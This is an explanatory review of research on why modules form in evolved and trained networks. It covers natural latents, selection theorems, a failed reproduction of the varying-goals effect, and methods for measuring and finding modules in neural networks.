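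Suppose two observers make the same predictions about a pair of parts, and each has a variable that accounts for everything the parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first observer's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's if and only if the first is a natural latent. A natural latent can be computed from either part alone, so it is something the parts have in common, and the second observer's variable must contain it. Conversely, the second observer might use either part as the variable, so the first observer's variable must be computable from each part alone. The result holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met.

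The theorem is about what information a model contains, so it doesn't imply that a network has a module for temperature. A network could spread the temperature across thousands of neurons, mixed with everything else it represents, and still satisfy the theorem.

Lang and colleagues had criticised this gap in 2023, noting that Wentworth's results did not address how a mind encodes its abstractions. They also worried that there had been no major experiments after more than three years of work. Wentworth fully agreed about the encoding and had made it the main focus of the previous month's research. On experiments, Wentworth mentioned some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and said the aim for now was to find the right concepts quickly, not to build a case that would convince others.

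The gap was still there in the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, which divides the remaining work into studying physical systems to find out which abstractions suit them, and examining trained networks to find general laws for how patterns in the data are represented inside them. Wentworth calls the second approach "wide open". With such laws, researchers could read the structure of the environment from a network without knowing in advance what to look for. The worldview of the 2019 review assumed that this structure turns up as modules.

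Even the first approach leaves a question about modularity open. Wentworth asks why nearly every technical diagram, from circuit plans to flow charts, consists of boxes joined by lines, and whether everything in nature can be described this way. One commenter suggested that people draw such diagrams because they can follow only a few interacting causes at a time. No simple diagram explains why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C. A simulation of the molecules can produce the right figure, but nobody draws a diagram of all the interactions because it would have too many arrows to follow. If the commenter is right, the world may look more modular than it is, because people write textbooks about the parts they can divide up. A network without this limit might not divide the world the same way.

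### Counting the settings that fit an interface

Wentworth and Lorell sketch a possible answer to the question of representation in *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* (2025). They imagine a training process that designs two electronic components in series. The pair must output the same digital signal it receives, either 0 or 1.

An interface is the set of signals that one part of a system may pass to another. This model has three interfaces, at the input, between the components and at the output, and each specifies which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. Only the input and output interfaces need to make sense to a user. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the input interface counts voltages below 1.2 as 0 and voltages above 3.5 as 1. The middle interface uses voltages below 0.5 or above 4.6 for 0, and voltages between 2.6 and 3.8 for 1. This middle encoding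 is odd, but it works as long as the second component interprets the voltages the same way.

Once all three interfaces are fixed, the components no longer constrain each other. The first component can have any parameters that turn acceptable inputs into acceptable middle voltages, and the second can have any that turn those into acceptable outputs. The number of workable settings for the whole system is therefore the product of the numbers for the two components, and the logarithms of these numbers add up:

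log N(whole) = log N(component 1) + log N(component 2)

Wentworth and Lorell guess that training will tend to settle on the interfaces that allow close to the largest number of settings. Suppose there are two candidates for the middle interface:

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that work for component 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Settings that work for component 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Settings that work for the whole | 16 | 25 |
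| Sum of logarithms (base 2) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2.32 + 2.32 = 4.64 |

Many settings of the first component work with interface A, but very few settings of the second do, so more combined settings use interface B. In a network with millions of parameters, small differences of this kind would multiply until nearly all workable settings used the same few interfaces.

The model assumes that modules already exist. Wentworth and Lorell start with two components, each with its own parameters, and ask which signals will pass between them. A theory of modularity would have to explain why a network without that division would develop one. *The Plan* presents the model only as a rough illustration of what an answer might look like, and as probably not the right approach.

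Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the internals of neural networks, objected that real training leaves few parameters free. Unless a task is very easy for the size of the network, the network can always use spare capacity to predict a little better or memorise a few more examples. As training continues, the number of workable settings shrinks until few are left to count.

Bushnaq suggested counting separately for each input instead. If part of a network stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, its parameters matter for questions about the tower but could take almost any value without changing the output on most other inputs. Researchers could look for groups of parameters that become free or constrained together, and treat each group as the mechanism for one skill or fact. This method would apply even to a network with no spare capacity overall, and it doesn't assume that the network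 is divided into components.

Counting settings also ignores how solutions are reached. A commenter on *The Plan* observed that evolution and gradient descent search only a small neighbourhood of designs at any time, so a common solution may still be hard to reach. The time to find a solution with 1,000 pieces is exponential in 1,000 if the pieces are useless until all are in place, but exponential in only 50 if they can be learned in useful chunks of at most 50. The commenter had not worked this out in detail. If the argument holds, a network's structure depends on the order in which it can learn things as well as on how many settings work.

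### A theorem for tasks that come in blocks

In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, proved a selection theorem that explicitly mentions modularity. The theorem concerns an agent that sees only part of its environment and has to remember the rest. The agent is tested with bets on whether a certain event will happen if a certain series of actions follows.

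The proof starts from the cost of a wrong bet. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.75. Its margin, the distance from an even chance, is 0.25. An agent that always bets on the event wins 75% of the time, and one that always bets against it wins 25% of the time. If the agent picks the wrong side with probability w, it wins with probability 0.75 − 0.5w. Nayebi defines regret as the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses:

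regret = 0.5w / 0.75 = 2w/3

With a regret of 0.05, w is 0.075. Wrong bets lose more at larger margins, so an agent with this regret picks the wrong side at most 7.5% of the time on any test with a margin of 0.25 or more.

The next step applies this to memory. Two histories end with the same observation, and a test's event has a probability of at least 0.75 after one history and at most 0.25 after the other. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet the same way after both. Its chances of being wrong then add up to 1, so its average regret is at least 1/3. When the pair of histories and the test are drawn at random, an agent with an average regret of 0.05 can therefore confuse the two histories at most 15% of the time.

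For the result on modularity, Nayebi assumes that the tests fall into separate blocks with no test in common. The agent's bets may depend on its history only through its memory. For each block, the share of cases in which the memory confuses histories that the block's tests tell apart is at most

2 × regret / (p × c)

where p is the proportion of tests that come from the block, and c depends on the margin and is 2/3 for a margin of 0.25. With two equally common blocks and a regret of 0.05, the limit is 30% for each. For a block that supplies a tenth of the tests, the formula gives 150%, which is no limit at all. As regret approaches zero, the confusion disappears in every block. The agent need not be optimal, and it may choose its bets partly at random.

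Nayebi calls this informational modularity. The memory keeps the distinctions that each block of tasks requires, but it need not have a separate part for each block. Suppose one block of tests depends on whether a door is open, another depends on whether a light is on, and the agent's memory has two binary units. One unit could store the state of the door and the other the state of the light. Or the first could store door XOR light and the second the state of the light. Both versions distinguish all four situations, so both satisfy the theorem, but in the second the agent has to combine both units to tell whether the door is open. A memory that recorded the agent's whole history would also satisfy the theorem.

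The theorem therefore puts no lower limit on Q or Qm. Nayebi expects "modular specialization" to appear in increasingly capable AI systems, but this doesn't follow from the proof. The setting also differs from MVG in that the blocks need not share any sub-goals, and the agent has to handle all of them at once, as in the specialisation model from biology.

Nayebi also shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither remembers more distinctions than the tests require, their memories must match up to a relabelling of the states. This resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the agreement here comes from shared tasks, while Wentworth expects it to come from the structure of the world. The two versions of the door-and-light memory also match up to relabelling, so agents can converge in this sense and still have different modules.

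## Attempts to reproduce and measure the effect in neural networks

A 2022 AI Safety Camp project started from the same puzzle as Wentworth's post. Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery ran the project with Wentworth as their mentor and published their work as a series of posts, *Selection Theorems: Modularity* (2022). They hoped to find theorems about when optimisation processes, including evolution and gradient descent, produce modules. They first needed a definition of a modular change of goal, and evidence that such changes have the effect Kashtan and Alon reported.

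### What counts as a modular change

Kashtan and Alon had not defined a modular change, because the shared parts of the goals they wrote were obvious. McDougall and colleagues proposed that a change from one goal to another is modular if there are two networks, one good at each goal, whose parameters differ only within a single module. The retina task fits this definition, because modular networks for its AND and OR goals need to differ only in their final part.

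A commenter objected that spare parameters make the definition too easy to satisfy. A network often needs only a tenth of its parameters for a task. It could then be switched between any two goals, however unrelated, by changing only that tenth, and the change would count as modular because the idle nine-tenths stayed the same. Bushnaq accepted the objection. A better definition would have to ignore idle parameters, which requires measuring how much each part of a network affects the output.

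Even a good definition would show only that modular solutions exist. The team argued that selection would favour them because a modular network has fewer parameters to adjust after a switch, which makes the search smaller. A blind search through 20 on/off settings has about a million possible combinations, compared with only 4 for 2 settings.

Gradient descent gains less from this because it follows the slope of the loss. The team tentatively estimated that, close to a solution, its running time grows somewhere between the square root of the number of parameters and the number itself. A module with a tenth of the parameters would then adapt only about 3 to 10 times faster. They expected a larger gain far from a solution. If they are right, the strength of the MVG effect depends on the training method.

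The argument also compares a modular network with a typical non-modular one. Some unusual non-modular network might need even fewer changes than the modular one, and the team took this possibility seriously only after their first experiment failed.

### The failed reproduction

The team evolved small networks on the retina task, with a fixed goal in some runs and alternating goals in others. Kashtan and Alon had found more than twice as much modularity with alternating goals as with a fixed one. The team's networks were not modular in either condition, even when the team tried other mutation rates, population sizes and ways of choosing parents.

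The team used a simpler rule for choosing parents than the 2005 experiment had, and they did not try the logic circuits, where the original effect was stronger. They argued that a general effect shouldn't depend on such details. That is a fair objection to MVG as the explanation for modules throughout biology, but it doesn't show that the 2005 result was wrong. Clune and colleagues had also found that varying goals added to the modularity that connection costs produced, so the effect has appeared in more than one group's program.

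Kashtan still had the original code and was willing to share it and help people run it. The team invited readers to repeat the logic circuit experiment, but no exact reproduction of either experiment seems to have appeared since.

Their explanation was that repeating the same switch selects networks tuned to that switch. A tangled network might, for example, have a single weight that changes its answer from AND to OR. Alternating between those two goals would favour this network at least as much as a modular one. In Clune and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the goal switched only once, and the modular networks adapted faster to a change that was new to all the networks. Finely tuned tangled networks may therefore handle familiar changes better than modular networks do, but unfamiliar changes worse.

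This does not explain why Kashtan and Alon's networks became modular under the same repeated switch. The team also considered that their program might be unable to find modular solutions at all. They planned to reproduce the connection cost experiment, which would help tell the two explanations apart. If the networks did not become modular there either, the program would be the more likely cause.

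The proposed remedy was to draw goals at random from a large set of goals that share the same sub-goals, and to repeat a goal rarely or never. This would prevent a network from becoming tuned to a particular switch between goals. The risk is that training never settles on a good solution because the goal keeps changing.

The team found more support for another of Wentworth's predictions. In early experiments on the retina task, modular solutions seemed to be broader than tangled ones, meaning that small changes to their parameters did less harm.

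### A test with handwritten digits

The team also suggested a version of the experiment for modern networks, and a reader tried it. Each image showed two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side. The network's second-to-last layer had only two units, so a modular network could recognise the digits separately, store one in each unit and combine them at the end.

Under the fixed goal, the network had to output x + y. Under the varying goal, it had to output ax + by, where a and b were random nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed every 10 epochs (passes through the training data). After 90 epochs, the network with the varying goal trained on x + y for another 10, so that both kinds of network finished on the same goal.

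To measure modularity, the reader kept one digit, swapped the other and recorded how much the activity inside the network changed:

change = |v − w| / √(|v| × |w|)

Here v and w are the vectors of unit activities before and after the swap, and the bars denote a vector's length. For example, suppose four units have activities (1, 0, 1, 0) and the first two handle the left digit. If a new left digit flips only those two, the activities become (0, 1, 1, 0) and the score is 1. If all four units instead depend on both digits and all flip, the score is about 1.41. A lower score indicates that each digit influences less of the network.

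The average score was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with the varying goal, over roughly four runs of each. This drop of about a fifth is larger than the spread between runs, and the experiment is a rare direct test of varying goals in a network trained in the modern way. But the result is weak evidence that modules formed, because units whose activity never changes also lower the score. If the tangled network above had a fifth unit stuck at 2, its score would fall from 1.41 to 0.82, below that of the modular network. The average also leaves out one or two runs in which a network with varying goals failed to learn anything. The reader was also unhappy with the measure, and named measurement as the main obstacle to a better experiment.

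### Why modularity is hard to measure

Q was designed for networks of links, so applying it to a neural network means treating weights as links. But a large weight does not always carry much information. Two strong connections can cancel each other out, and a unit that never switches on sends nothing, however large its weights. Weight-based measures usually also ignore biases, the adjustable constants that help determine whether a unit switches on. McDougall and colleagues compared a measure based on weights with one based on the units' responses to one another, and found that one could show significant modularity while the other showed none.

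Measures of shared activity have a different problem because two modules can be active together without exchanging a signal. If one module of a network counts the ducks in a picture and another counts the shadows, the two counts rise and fall together because ducks cast shadows.

Activity and wiring can also become modular at different times. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, trained with a penalty on the information their parts share. Their activity became more modular early in training, while their connections did so more gradually. The penalty drove both increases, rather than a change of goal.

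McDougall and colleagues proposed to measure communication by intervention. An experimenter would force part B of a network to take values that don't match the current input, and see how part C responds. The information B sends to C would be

I(B→C) = Σ P(b) × P(c | do(b)) × log₂ [ P(c | do(b)) / P(c) ]

The sum runs over all values b and c of the two parts. P(b) is how often B normally takes the value b, "do(b)" means that the experimenter has forced B to take it, and P(c) is how often C takes the value c across all these interventions. If B and C each copy the same random bit from the input, they always agree, so their ordinary mutual information is one bit. But forcing B to change has no effect on C, so the interventional measure gives zero. If C copies B instead, it gives one bit.

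The team would score a whole network by finding the division into two parts that exchange the least information, then dividing the average exchange over all divisions by this minimum. An average of 6 bits and a minimum of 2 would give a score of 3. A network of 100 units has about 6 × 10²⁹ such divisions, so researchers would have to sample them. Very small parts also send little information because they are small, and the team had not decided how to correct for that. They had checked the basic formula only on a thought experiment with coins.

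They later doubted that modules should consist of neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a network's real parts might be patterns of activity spread across many neurons.

### Clusters of neurons in trained networks

The best-known evidence for modules in ordinary trained networks came from Daniel Filan's group at Berkeley. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan, Hod and colleagues looked for groups of neurons linked strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), reports a fuller set of experiments.

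Filan's measure is roughly the share of link weight at a cluster's neurons that leads out of the cluster, averaged over clusters. For comparison, Filan shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The table shows results for ten clusters in networks that had 90% of their weights removed during training. Dropout is a training method that switches off random neurons at each step.

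| Images | Dropout | Weight leaving a cluster: trained | Weight leaving a cluster: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 71% | 74% |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 67% | 74% |
| Clothing | No | 70% | 73% |
| Clothing | Yes | 65% | 73% |

The differences are reliable but small. Of the 40 trained networks, 39 were more clustered than all 320 of their shuffled versions. About two-thirds of the weight still leaves a typical cluster, so these are weak modules at best. When Filan looked for two clusters instead of ten, no trained network stood out from its shuffled versions.

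Networks that memorised random labels for 3,000 images of random noise were also more clustered than their shuffled versions, even though that task has no parts for modules to match. Filan also trained networks on pairs of images. Some were trained to add the classes of two unrelated images and output the last digit of the sum, and others to output the class that both images shared. The addition networks were more clustered than the same-class networks relative to their shuffled versions, but not in absolute terms. Since each network's goal stayed fixed, this is at most partial support for the idea that a task with separable parts produces modules without any change of goal.

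The clusters had some function, since removing one was more likely to harm accuracy than removing a random group of neurons of the same size. However, they did not specialise in particular classes of image.

Filan's early result may also depend on the choice of measure. In 2022, McDougall and colleagues reported that, according to Filan, repeating the experiments with another measure had shown no modularity beyond chance. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) described the clusters in pre-trained models as "highly enmeshed". They made networks more modular by penalizing links between clusters during training, but this selects for modularity directly and so doesn't test MVG.

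These results matter for an explanation Bushnaq found attractive in 2022. As a network grows, tuning every interaction between its parameters becomes harder, until the only practical way to find a good solution is to set many interactions to zero. This would explain why the small networks of 2005 were tangled while organisms and large modern networks were modular. But it assumes that large networks are modular, and clusters of neurons are poor evidence for that.

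### Modules that cut across neurons

More recent work supports the team's doubt about neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for modules among combinations of neurons. Suppose one neuron's activity is A + B and another's is A − B, where A and B are signals for two different tasks. Removing either neuron damages both tasks. But the sum of the two activities depends only on A, and the difference only on B, so removing one of these combinations damages only one task.

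Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to separate the parts of the network used for two tasks that require different computations: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Their score is high when removing the part for each task harms that task and spares the other. They compared networks with two activation functions, softplus and tanh, which are rules for turning a unit's input into its output.

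| Parts consist of | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Combinations found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Combinations found by a more flexible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers concluded that tanh networks were not modular. This is correct at the level of neurons, but the other two rows show that the tasks still depend on largely separate parts of the activity. Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models, but for these they relied mainly on checking whether each part grouped similar inputs together.

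Anyone using the method must specify which two functions to look for, and the researchers chose the two cognitive tasks because they have so little in common. The method would also miss some arrangements, such as the memory that stores door XOR light in one unit and the light in another, because no linear combination of the two units gives the state of the door. The experiment found structure in networks trained on many tasks, but it did not vary goals over time, so it did not test whether changing goals had caused that structure.

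Bushnaq's own later work looks for parts in a network's parameters instead of its activity. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's parameters into components that meet three conditions:

- Together, the components add up to the original parameters.
- Each input needs as few components as possible.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

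One component might hold a single fact, as in Bushnaq's Eiffel Tower example, even if the component involves neurons in several layers. In three toy networks whose mechanisms the team already knew, the method recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One of these networks computed more functions than it had neurons, so each function could not have had its own neuron.

The first version took a lot of compute to run and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more robust method that worked on slightly larger networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applied a further version to a small language model with 67 million parameters, splitting its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in a layer's input and produces one pattern in its output. Only about 10,000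 of the pieces were in use.

This is progress towards describing a real network's working parts, including its attention layers, which move information between words and were hard to analyze with earlier methods. It does not yet measure modularity. The method favors descriptions that use few pieces per input, so sparse use is partly built in, and 10,000 pieces could still be densely interconnected. Researchers would still have to show that the pieces group into modules. None of the three studies varied the training goal.

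### Other causes under test

Some recent experiments test explanations of modularity that rival MVG. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes agents trained by trial and error to navigate simple environments. As the researchers increased a penalty during training, separate modules emerged for horizontal and vertical movement, but performance collapsed when they increased it much further. That fits Wentworth's view that penalties produce modules only within a limited range. The 2022 team had hoped to produce a readable "goal module" in such an agent by varying its objective while keeping the navigation skills it needed the same, but in this experiment the modules came from the penalty.

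Noise may also make networks modular, as a commenter suggested to the team in 2022. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular tasks learned non-modular solutions when their neurons had no noise, or noise of a constant size. Modular wiring emerged with a penalty modelled on Poisson noise, which grows with the strength of the signal. Friedlander and colleagues found a similar contrast in evolution, where multiplicative mutations produced modules and additive ones did not. In both cases the goal was modular, but it did not have to change for modules to emerge.
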